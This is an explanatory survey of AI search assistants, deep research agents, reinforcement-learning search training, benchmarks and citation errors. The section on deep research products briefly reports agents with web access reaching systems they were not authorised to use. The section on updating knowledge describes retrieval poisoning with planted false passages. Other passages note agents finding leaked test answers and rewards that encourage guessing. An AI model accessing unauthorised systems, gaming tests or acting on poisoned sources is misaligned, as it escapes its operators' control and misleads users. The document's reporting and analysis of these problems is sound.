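Microsoft released its new Bing in preview on 7 February 2023, using OpenAI's technology. Microsoft (2023) promised better search, more complete answers, a chat feature and help with writing, but did not list accuracy. Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being first. Goldman reported in *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (2023) that the product carried advertisements from the beginning and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race in search was starting that day. Later that month Jordi Ribas, who led Bing's engineering, explained that the system wrote its own search queries and gave the model the results, partly to reduce inaccuracies.

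Google had announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, the day before Microsoft's event. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Bard would draw on the web for fresh, high-quality responses, and that testing would make sure they were grounded in real-world information. But most of Bard's early replies had no links that a person could check.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browser in March 2023, first to a small group of testers, and named WebGPT among its inspirations. The announcement gave accuracy as a reason more explicitly than Microsoft's or Google's did. OpenAI argued that access to outside information could help with hallucinations and recent events, and that references would let people check the answers. On 3 July it switched browsing off because people could use it to get the full text of web pages, which OpenAI said was unfair to the pages' owners. Browsing came back in late September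 with direct links to sources, and neither the suspension nor the return was a response to wrong answers.

Google tested written answers in its search engine from May 2023 and opened them to everyone in the United States a year later as AI Overviews. These summaries appear above the usual results, and Google promoted them mainly as a way to save people the work of piecing information together. AI Mode, a separate page for longer questions and follow-ups, began as an experiment in March 2025 and opened to all users in the United States that May. Google said it used the model's reasoning to improve factual accuracy, and that AI Mode would show ordinary results when confidence in an answer was low.

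ChatGPT search followed in October 2024, after a trial under the name SearchGPT. OpenAI mainly argued that finding a useful answer on the web often takes several searches and a lot of reading. Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, saying that recent data would make Claude more accurate and that citations would let people check its answers. Companies have since added research modes, which search for much longer. The ordinary assistants have also kept changing. Between March and July 2026, ChatGPT offered search with four model versions, from 5.2 to 5.5.

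### From the question to the cited answer

Companies describe the main steps in similar terms but give few details, and most of the figures come from outsiders. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it prepares an answer. This data usually includes the search queries, the pages returned and the pages cited. The study used up to 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and asked most of them 20 times.

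Some search assistants let the model decide whether to search, and others search every time. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 380 requests for mental health information to each of three models through their developers' APIs. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for 50.3 percent of them and Google's gemini-3.5-flash for 88.2 percent, while Perplexity's Sonar always searches. When gpt-5.4-mini did not search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters. Users may therefore assume that a system searched when it gave a closed-book answer, and the only sign is that the answer has no links.

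The model then turns the question into search queries. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT almost never searched with the person's exact words. For about two thirds of the answers to Chinese questions, versions 5.3 and 5.5 searched only in English, which limits the sources the answer can draw on. Google's AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and runs many searches on them at once, an approach Google calls "query fan-out". The table gives averages per answer for ChatGPT. Its Instant settings reply quickly, while its Thinking setting reasons for longer.

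| ChatGPT version | Search queries | Rounds of searching | Main pages retrieved | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 1.18 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| 5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 1.06 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 3.20 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| 5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 1.04 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

Versions 5.2 and 5.4 answered only about 30 of the questions, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The last column also includes some supporting pages that ChatGPT attached to a source but did not display separately.

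Only the Thinking setting regularly searched again after seeing some results, as ReAct did. Its later queries were narrower. The share that restricted the search to one website rose from 25 percent in the first round to 55 percent afterwards, and the share with a phrase in quotation marks rose from 1 to 23 percent. It seldom needed more than one round for simple facts. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the extra searches improved the answers.

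Perplexity runs its own web crawler, which revisits news sites more than once an hour and slower sites every few days. To choose among the pages, the system first ranks them roughly with a version of BERT. The language model then picks out what is relevant, a step Yarats called "the final ranking task". He considered this less biased than Google's ranking, because a language model responds to a page's information rather than to the signals that Google's engineers optimise for. Website owners have since started to adapt their pages to language models, a practice called generative engine optimisation.

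The order of search results matters less than one might expect, as ChatGPT 5.5 still cited 19 percent of the pages ranked below fifteenth. Pages with long extracts were cited more often. About 17 percent of the extracts from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with 2 percent of those from uncited pages. A long extract may give the model enough evidence to write from, but its length may also just reflect the kind of website.

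Finally, the model writes the answer and places the links. WebGPT collected its quotations before it wrote, so its answers could draw only on those quotations and its weights. Companies have published little about how their assistants match links to sentences, so outsiders cannot easily rule out the mismatch that Metzler and colleagues feared.

### Telescopes and glue

Google's first advertisement for Bard contained an error. When asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old, Bard gave an answer that included the claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such picture in 2004. After Reuters reported the error on 8 February 2023, the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion.

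Bard most likely misread a source. In September 2022, NASA announced that astronomers had, for the first time, used the Webb telescope to take a direct image of a planet outside our solar system. This was the telescope's first such image, and a small change in wording makes it the first ever taken. But the advertisement showed no source, so Bard may have answered from its weights, in which case it failed by not searching. LaMDA's research phase, which searched for evidence on a drafted claim, was designed to catch such errors.

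The AI Overviews error came from the choice of source. In May 2024, days after the launch, a person searched for what to do when cheese doesn't stick to pizza, and the overview suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice matched a joke posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier. The search had found a relevant text and the model had summarised it accurately, much as GopherCite had quoted Red Bull's slogan as evidence that the drink gives people wings. On an ordinary results page, the person would have seen a forum thread and a pseudonym, the kind of context that Shah and Bender wanted search systems to preserve.

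Another overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on an article from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that a geology software company had reposted. Hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, so choosing a different page would not have helped, and the system should have shown no overview. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote at the end of May that AI Overviews did not generally make things up as chatbots do, and that most errors came from misread queries, misread web pages or a lack of good information. Google then limited the use of satire and forum posts in overviews and improved its detection of nonsensical questions.

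### What companies do not disclose

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT search uses outside search providers and content from partners, but has not said how it ranks pages or chooses which ones to cite. Researchers who want to study an assistant often use the company's API instead, because it is easier to automate. To test how well this works, Jiang and colleagues sent their 80 questions to OpenAI's API 20 times each, with web search on and with models matching ChatGPT 5.3 and 5.5. They also collected up to five pages of Google results for each question.

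Together, Google's results and all the pages the API retrieved included only 28.3 percent of the pages that ChatGPT 5.3 cited and 26.2 percent of those that ChatGPT 5.5 cited, but about half of the websites it cited. The API's own citations matched ChatGPT's more closely, but for version 5.5 only 23.3 percent of the pages the API cited ever appeared among ChatGPT's citations.

Part of the mismatch is ordinary variation between runs. When Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, only about 30 percent of the pages retrieved in either run appeared in both. Across 20 runs, over 40 percent of the pages appeared only once. But the comparison between ChatGPT and the API pooled 20 runs of each, so chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The researchers gave the API no system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation), while ChatGPT has its own.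 They could not tell how much of the difference came from these instructions and how much from a different search service or ranking.

Other comparisons also found differences between chat interfaces and APIs. In *Sources of Truth*, ChatGPT gave 22.0 citations per response, while gpt-5.4-mini, through the API, gave 3.8. ChatGPT drew on 641 websites for its English answers alone, while the API model cited 31 in the whole audit. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a chat interface and an API cited no pages in common for 37 percent of the prompts in one safety test and 42 percent in another. A safety or accuracy test run through an API may therefore measure a system that most people never use.

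Different companies' assistants have even less in common. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared four of them, including ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, by giving them the same prompts on 6 June 2026. In 85 percent of the pairwise comparisons, the two assistants' answers had no cited page in common. A single product can also change without notice. Two of Jiang and colleagues' ChatGPT sessions switched to a different model, one after 14 answers and the other after 16, and the researchers discovered this only because they checked which model had produced each answer.

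## Deep research agents

For an ordinary answer, ChatGPT's Thinking setting ran about three rounds of searches. A deep research agent keeps searching for minutes or hours, reads up to hundreds of pages and writes a cited report.

In a deep research agent, the model decides after each result what to look up next and when to stop, whereas a pipeline follows steps its designer fixed in advance. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a cycle in which the model works out what is still missing, writes a query and adds the retrieved passages to its input, until it judges that it has enough. ReAct gave frozen models this control through a prompt, while the companies behind deep research products trained their models to use it.

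### The products

Google released Gemini Deep Research to paying subscribers on 11 December 2024. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) gives the example of a graduate student preparing a presentation on sensors for self-driving cars. The system writes a research plan, which the student can revise or approve. It then searches repeatedly, using what it has learned to choose the next search, and after a few minutes writes a report with links. Citron promoted it as a way to save hours, an estimate that assumes a person would otherwise read everything the system browses.

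Google explains on its *Gemini Deep Research* product page that the model decides which parts of the plan it can work on at the same time and which must wait for earlier results. A session can take in hundreds of pages. Gemini accepts up to a million tokens of input, and Google added RAG so that the system can also look up what it read earlier in the session. The designers still fix the overall order of plan, research and report, while the model controls the searching during the research stage.

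OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with deep research in ChatGPT, which ran on a version of its o3 model and took 5 to 30 minutes per report. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised thorough, precise and reliable work with clear citations. It acknowledged that the system still hallucinated, though less than existing ChatGPT models in the company's own tests. It also said the system could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict the system's searches to websites they trust.

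Perplexity and Anthropic launched research modes in 2025. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares seven products, including ones from ByteDance, xAI and Alibaba. Some of these products ask the user about the scope of a request before they start. Alibaba's Qwen has this step built in, and *IntentRL* (2026) describes adding it to OpenAI's agent by running a separate model first.

In October 2026, TWiT.tv's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. By then companies were also selling agents that could act as well as read, performing tasks such as ordering food and booking rides (Shivam, *AI in 2026*, 2026). During the year, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their agents with web access had reached systems they were not authorised to use, a kind of danger the WebGPT team had raised in 2021. In September, OpenAI said it would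 pause tool use by its most capable models.

### Learning to search from the final answer

WebGPT learned to browse from thousands of human demonstrations. OpenAI trained deep research with reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, but its announcement does not describe the reward. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, published a complete method of this kind, with no demonstrations at all. They used Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, in versions with 3 and 7 billion weights. Each training attempt goes as follows:

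1. The model receives a question and short instructions on the format.
2. It reasons in writing, then writes either a search query or an answer, which it encloses in special markers.
3. If it wrote a query, a program retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the text. If it wrote neither, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink.
4. The model continues until it answers or uses up its permitted actions.
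5. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the quantity to increase is

(1/n) × Σ Iₜ × min( ratioₜ × Aₜ, clipped ratioₜ × Aₜ )

where t runs over every token in the attempt, and ratioₜ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Aₜ, the advantage, estimates how much better the attempt turned out than the model could expect at that point. Clipping keeps the ratio within a narrow range around 1, so that one lucky attempt can't change the model too much. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2 and the advantage is +1, raising a token's probability by half earns no more than raising it by a fifth.

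The mask Iₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved text, and n is the number of tokens the model wrote. Suppose an attempt contains 150 tokens from the model and 450 from Wikipedia. Without the mask, three quarters of the terms would push the model to make Wikipedia's words more or less probable, although the model did not write them. *SSRL* (2025) reports that masking also helped when a model wrote its own "search results" from memory.

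The table gives exact-match percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model. The average covers seven datasets, but training used only two of them, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. MuSiQue's questions chain several facts together.

| Method | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.4 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| One search, no further training | 34.9 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
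| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 without masking | 38.8 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 10.8 | 34.3 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

Jin and colleagues report a gain over a single search of 41 percent, or about 13 percentage points. For the smaller model, the gain was 20 percent, or 5.5 points. Two methods that prompted the 7-billion-parameter model to search repeatedly, without training it, averaged 23.9 and 20.6, below the score for one search, which suggests that a small model needs training to benefit from repeated searches.

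Part of the gain comes from training on similar questions, since the single-search system had no such training. But the gains across datasets suggest that the model also learned to search. On the four sets of questions that need several facts, it gained 13 to 22 points, though it had trained on only one of them. On TriviaQA and PopQA, where one lookup is usually enough, it gained 5 to 7. Older methods remain competitive on such questions. Fusion-in-Decoder scored 51.4 on Natural Questions in 2020, reading 100 passages and using about a ninth of the weights.

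With a single reward at the end, training can't tell which step failed. If the model plans well but a search returns the wrong page, the plan becomes less probable along with everything else. Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, therefore trained planning separately, with a reward for breaking a question into the same steps as a person had:

plan reward = 2 × matching steps / (steps in the model's plan + steps in the person's plan)

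If the person wrote three steps and the model wrote four that include all three, the reward is 6/7, or 0.86. The order of the steps doesn't matter. On four sets of multi-step questions, their system averaged 37.6 percent, against 32.4 for Search-R1, but they used the weaker of Search-R1's two 7-billion-weight versions. The stronger one averages 36.1 on the same sets, which shrinks the advantage from 5.2 points to 1.5.

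Liu and colleagues improved the retriever instead. A passage can answer an agent's current query and still mislead its later reasoning. They therefore trained the retriever to favour passages that are relevant to the query and lead the agent to the correct final answer. They then trained the agent again with the better retriever, and repeated both steps. This brings back joint training, with the retriever and agent trained in turn.

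### What the reward leaves out

WebGPT's reward model scored each answer together with its references, but Search-R1's reward depends on the answer alone. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether the model recalled it from its weights, guessed it, or took it from a retrieved passage, even one from an unreliable source. The model gets no reward for citing a page or for stopping its search once it has the evidence.

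The reward also encourages guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, as they did at TREC in 2001, so a model that is unsure loses nothing by inventing a plausible answer. A penalty for wrong answers would change this, as it did for Watson on *Jeopardy!*

An exact-match reward has two advantages over WebGPT's. A program can check a match almost instantly, without human raters, and a model can't get the reward by choosing references that look convincing, a danger Nakano and colleagues saw in their own method.

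Still, the method works only for questions with a short, known answer. A report on trends in car sensors has no reference answer, so developers need a person or another model to judge it. They must then decide again what to judge. If the judge rewards polish without opening the links, the citations go unchecked, as they would under Search-R1's reward.

### BrowseComp

Questions with short answers also make convenient tests. In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Question writers started from a fact and described it with clues that each fit many things but together fit only one. One question asks for a paper from a particular conference, within a six-year range, whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Checking a proposed paper takes a few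 searches, but finding it could mean looking up who wrote each of thousands of papers and where they studied.

When the BrowseComp benchmark was released, OpenAI's deep research answered 51.5 percent of its questions correctly. GPT-4o with ordinary browsing answered 1.9 percent, so web access was of little use without persistence. People working without AI help solved 29 percent and mostly gave up on the others after two hours. Scores rose quickly, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported 84 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

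These scores show that agents have become very good at finding an obscure fact when a definite answer exists. They don't measure how well agents make the choices that matter in a report, such as which of several conflicting sources to trust or what to leave out. An agent with access to the open web may also find a test's published answers instead of working them out. OpenAI found that the answers to GAIA, an earlier test of questions that require browsing and other tools, had leaked widely online, and it blocked several websites before it reported a score of 67 percent for deep research.

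### Links that lead nowhere

A report's citations can be wrong in ways that a test of short answers doesn't detect. *ReportBench* (2025), which tests agents on writing academic surveys, gives an example of each of the two main faults. In the first, OpenAI's agent accurately described a paper on turning questions into database queries but credited it to a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published on the subject but had not worked on that paper. The name may have come from the model's training data. In the second, a report described a system that counts bus passengers on video and cited a web address that does not exist.

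In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often the second fault occurs. They tested the links in answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. If a link was dead, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, to see whether the page had once existed. They counted the link as invented if they found no copy. The last two columns are percentages of each system's links.

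| System | Links per question | Invented | Dead, including invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5 | 10.1 |
| Eight models with ordinary search | 3.0 to 24.3 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Rao and colleagues report that the two agents together invented 10.7 percent of their links, more than double the rate of the search models. But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the search models did on average. The combined rate therefore reflects Gemini more than agents in general. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent that writes from many pages may blend their addresses into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's may be limited to linking to pages it has visited. Neither company has published enough to confirm this.

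The rates are also approximate. The archive doesn't hold every page, so some links counted as invented were probably real. Some invented links may also have been missed, because the researchers did not count links to websites that blocked their checking program.

Invented links were easy to reduce in three search models. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a tool that checks whether a link works, the share of dead links fell below 1 percent for each. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds.

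A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, as in the Kulkarni example. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim 1 if its source supports it fully, 0 if partly and −1 if not at all. If a report has ten cited claims, of which seven have full support, one has partial support and two have none, its average score is 0.5 and its rate of full support is 70 percent. Both numbers are useful because the average, unlike the rate, distinguishes partial support from none.

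*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that the typical failure of these agents is shifting from wrong answers to wrong citations. This shift would be a natural result of rewarding only the answers, but developers have published too little about their rewards to show that this is the cause.

### Agents against fixed pipelines

Every extra step an agent takes requires time and computing power, and for many questions a pipeline may do just as well. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, January 2026) compared a pipeline with an agent on four collections: Natural Questions, FEVER, a set of finance questions and a forum about English grammar. The pipeline decided whether to search by comparing the question with examples, always rewrote the query, and used a separate program to rerank the results. The agent could only search or answer, but it chose when to search,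 how to word the query and whether to search again.

The agent was slightly better than the pipeline at deciding whether to search on the finance and grammar collections, where it is clear which questions belong. On FEVER, it searched for only 49.3 percent of the claims it should have checked, against 84.4 percent for the pipeline. This low figure means the agent often answered without searching, although Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute it to unnecessary searches.

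The agent was better than the pipeline at wording queries. On a scale where 100 means that the relevant documents are at the top of the list, the agent averaged 55.6 across the four collections, the pipeline 52.8, and a plain search with the user's own words 50.3. About 70 percent of the agent's lead over the pipeline came from Natural Questions. On the finance and grammar collections, the plain search beat both, so rewriting the query made the results worse.

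With reranking, the pipeline averaged 49.5 on the finance and grammar collections, against 43.9 for the agent. The agent could search again if the results were poor, but this helped little because it did so only 10 percent of the time, and about half of the documents it then retrieved were ones it had already found.

On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long. Ferrazzi and colleagues concluded that neither design is always better and suggested adding a reranker to agents.

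Their test put agents at a disadvantage because most questions had only one or two relevant documents, which left little for a second search to add. The agent also had not been trained to search as Search-R1 was, and it searched fixed collections instead of the web. The results are consistent with those of Jin and colleagues, whose largest gains came on questions that combine several facts. An agent is most likely to be worth its cost when the second query depends on the result of the first. For a question that one good page can answer, a pipeline with a reranker is cheaper and often finds the page more reliably.

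## Whether knowledge could be updated, and at lower cost

Early on, researchers hoped that retrieval would let people correct a system by editing its text collection, and that a model able to look facts up would cost less than one that had to memorise them.

Developers can always update a system by retraining it. Here, a system's knowledge counts as updatable in the strict sense only if changing the collection changes the answer without retraining the retriever or the reader.

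### Swapping one Wikipedia for another

Lewis and colleagues ran this test on the original RAG model in 2020. They built two indexes, one from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and one from that of December 2018, and listed 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between those dates. They asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right person for each year.

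| Index | Leaders in 2016 | Leaders in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2016 | 70 | 4 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 12 | 68 |

The weights stayed the same, so changing the index is what changed the answers. RAG passed the test, although it was wrong about nearly a third of the posts even with the matching index. With the newer index, it still named the old leader for about ten of the 82 posts. Those names could have come from the weights or from 2018 pages that mention a former president.

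The test was also easier than real use. Lewis and colleagues replaced the whole encyclopedia at once, which removed the outdated pages. On the web, an article about the previous president stays online beside the article about the new one, so the retriever has to find the right page and the reader has to take the dates into account.

### Questions whose answers change

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) tests systems on current news. Every Saturday, the team posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly quizzes of CNN, *USA Today* and *The Week*, and immediately ran several systems on them. The table covers 1,470 questions from June 2022 to June 2023. The last column gives exact-match scores when systems wrote answers without seeing the choices.

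| System | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no documents | 44.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3, Wikipedia of December 2018 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-3, news articles from a Google search | 66.5 | 34.6 |
| RAG, Wikipedia of December 2018 | 27.4 | 2.4 |
| RAG, news articles from a Google search | 46.9 | 17.5 |

GPT-3 scored slightly worse with an old index than with none, while fresh articles more than doubled its score on written answers. Using Google, the researchers correctly answered 96.7 percent of a sample of 300 multiple-choice questions, so most answers were easy to find.

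In the first six weeks, GPT-3 with Google answered 52 percent of the questions correctly. It got 34 percent wrong because the search results lacked the needed information, and 13 percent wrong because it misread them. When the articles lacked the answer, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated one from its weights instead of reporting that it had found nothing.

The newest pages aren't always the best ones, because a question about "this week" needs articles from the week it was asked. Accuracy held up for about a day after the questions appeared, then dropped substantially as the gap widened between the date of the question and the dates of the search results.

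Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, took the opposite approach with a test called FreshQA, which keeps its questions and updates the answers. Its 500 test questions come in four equal groups:

- answers that almost never change, such as the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping;
- answers that change over several years, such as how many models Tesla sells;
- answers that change within a year, such as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award;
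- questions with a false premise, such as the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

Vu and colleagues put Google results into GPT-4's prompt along with five worked examples. They sorted the results by date, with the newest closest to the question. The table shows scores from 26 April 2023 under a strict rule, which gives credit only if every claim in the answer is accurate and up to date. The Google column shows the score for the answer box or, if there was none, the text of the top result.

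| Questions | GPT-4 alone | Google alone | Perplexity | GPT-4 with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.6 | 39.6 | 52.2 | 75.6 |
| Never change | 64.3 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 94.4 |
| Change over years | 4.0 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 77.6 |
| Change within a year | 12.0 | 32.0 | 38.4 | 59.2 |
| False premise | 33.9 | 11.3 | 37.1 | 71.0 |

The strict rule puts GPT-4 without search at a disadvantage, because it penalises answers with outdated details. When only the main answer had to be right, search still raised GPT-4's score from 46.4 to 77.8 percent. But even with search, it got two in five of the fastest-changing questions wrong.

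Sorting the results by date made only a small difference. With plain text extracts, GPT-4 scored 74.8 percent when the results were in date order and 72.4 percent when they were shuffled.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy when they answer later questions from memory. *NeoQA* (2025) extended RealTime QA's questions to September 2024 and found that scores fell over time for every model tested, including a version of GPT-4 Turbo whose training data ended in December 2023. Because the decline was steady across models, missing knowledge is a likelier cause than harder questions.

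In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on FreshQA. On average, the models answered 56.4 percent of the questions correctly without search and 72.6 percent with their developers' own search tools. These scores aren't comparable with those of 2023, because many answers have changed and a language model graded the responses. On SimpleQA, whose answers stay the same, search raised the average from 30.8 to 87.7 percent. Search therefore helped the models much more with fixed facts than with FreshQA's mixture of changing facts and false premises.

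Agents that search many times also have trouble with recent facts. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes LiveBrowseComp, a test of little-known facts published in the previous ninety days. Agents that did well on BrowseComp, OpenAI's 2025 set of questions about hard-to-find facts, mostly failed on LiveBrowseComp. Because the facts were both new and obscure, the result doesn't show how much each quality contributed to the difficulty. It suggests, though, that high BrowseComp scores partly reflect what the agents already knew.

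Tests of changing facts need regular updates. FreshQA's maintainers check its answers every week, and *OKBench* (2025) notes that this requires regular human work. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) tries to automate the process with three cooperating agents that find new facts on the web and write questions about them, 400 in English and 400 in Chinese so far. It grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a successful search.

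### A reader that answers from memory

A reader that keeps giving the answer in its weights defeats even a perfectly fresh index. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, measured how often this happens. They took questions that a T5 reader had answered correctly and changed the answer in the passage, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They then calculated

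memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If the reader outputs "Germany" for 20 of 100 altered passages, "Taiwan" for 50 and something else for the other 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29 percent.

For a reader trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5 percent on those whose answers had not. Correction therefore failed mainly on facts the reader had learned, which are the ones an update has to replace. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio also rose with the reader's size, from under 15 percent for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion.

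Training the reader on passages with altered answers taught it to rely on the passage over its memory, reducing the ratio from 27.1 to 1.9 percent. It also improved accuracy by 4 to 7 points on ordinary questions unlike those in training.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) argues that this reliance on memory arose partly because Longpre and colleagues had trained their reader on only one retrieved passage per question. Fusion-in-Decoder, which is trained on many passages per question, answered from memory in less than 3.6 percent of cases on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on TriviaQA. It did so more often when fewer of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Longpre and colleagues had similarly found that readers trained with a poor retriever learned to ignore the passages it returned.

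A reader that always relied on the retrieved passage would be easy to update but sometimes wrong. *Astute RAG*, a 2025 study cited in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), found that about 70 percent of the passages retrieved through a commercial search engine did not contain the answer. When the model's memory and the passages disagreed, the memory was right 47.4 percent of the time, so neither source should be preferred automatically.

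Ease of updating also helps attackers. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites an experiment in which adding five false passages per question to a collection made the system give the attacker's answer about 90 percent of the time.

### Updates that change too much

An update should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, enlarged a collection of web pages from one part to seven and kept the model, the prompt and the number of retrieved documents the same. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered 400 questions from Natural Questions twice with each collection.

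Running the model twice matters because its answers vary even when nothing has changed. Ning therefore subtracted this ordinary variation:

excess churn = disagreement between the two collections − disagreement between repeated runs on one collection

Answers from the two collections differed in meaning 21.1 percent of the time, about 10 points more than the 10.9 percent for repeated runs on the same collection, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. On one question, the model answered *The Devastator* twice with the small collection and *The Executor*, a different ship, twice with the large one. On another, about who plays a character in the television series *Line of Duty*, two replies of "unknown" became two correct answers.

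Such gains and losses nearly cancel out in an average score. For 40 of the 400 questions, both runs on each collection gave the same answer, but that answer differed between collections. This happened on only five of 200 questions from TriviaQA. Ning added pages but didn't update any, so the study doesn't show what an ordinary news update would do. But a company that checks only average accuracy after rebuilding its index could miss many changed answers.

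### A smaller model with a store

The hope that retrieval would lower costs combines three claims. The first is that a small model with a retrieval store can match a larger model without one.

RETRO was the best-known evidence for this claim, but it had matched GPT-3 only in predicting text, and overlap between the test passages and its retrieval database had improved its score somewhat.

Results on question answering supported the claim better. On the version of TriviaQA that allows a direct comparison, Lewis and colleagues reported scores of 68.0 percent for RAG and 60.5 percent for the largest T5, which had about 18 times as many weights and extra training on facts.

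The claim also holds for some questions with recent models. The table shows the results of Aboah Boateng and colleagues. In it, "search" means the developer's own search tool.

| Model | SimpleQA, no search | SimpleQA, search | FreshQA, no search | FreshQA, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7 | 85.6 | 45.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 88.0 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 52.6 | 75.2 |
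| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3 | 85.9 | 61.0 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 88.7 | 62.6 | 75.6 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini with search did far better than any larger model without it, and search narrowed the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o from 25 points to 2. On FreshQA, the gap narrowed only from 14 points to 11, and GPT-4o-mini with search equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro without it. A retrieval store can replace facts stored in a model, but the model still needs other abilities to recognise a false premise or choose between an old report and a new one.

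Search helped even less with HotpotQA, whose questions combine two facts. GPT-4o's exact match was 38.1 percent without search and 37.6 percent with it. Scoring may explain part of this, because models that search tend to write longer answers. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 began 78 percent of its answers with phrases such as "Based on the search results". Of the answers that failed the exact-match test, 62 percent contained the correct answer.

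These results also suggest why companies add search results to a model's input instead of building models like RETRO. RETRO has special layers for retrieved text, and its store holds vectors from one encoder, so changing the encoder requires rebuilding the index. Aboah Boateng and colleagues connected five models from three companies to the same outside search services without retraining them. With the better of the two main services tested, the models averaged 86.1 percent on SimpleQA, less than two points below their average with the developers' own tools.

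### Facts as text and facts as weights

The second claim is that storing facts as text takes fewer resources than storing them in weights. EfficientQA had supported this for disk space in 2020, when systems with compressed text beat closed-book models of the same size. But a system that searches stored text also uses compute for every search.

Search tools from the model developers cost $10 per thousand questions for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study and $35 for the Gemini models. Outside services were much cheaper:

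| Search method | SimpleQA accuracy | FreshQA accuracy | Cost per thousand questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 56.4 | $0 |
| Developer's own tool | 87.7 | 72.6 | $20.00 |
| BrightData | 86.1 | 68.0 | about $1.80 |
| Serper | 83.3 | 67.3 | about $0.67 |

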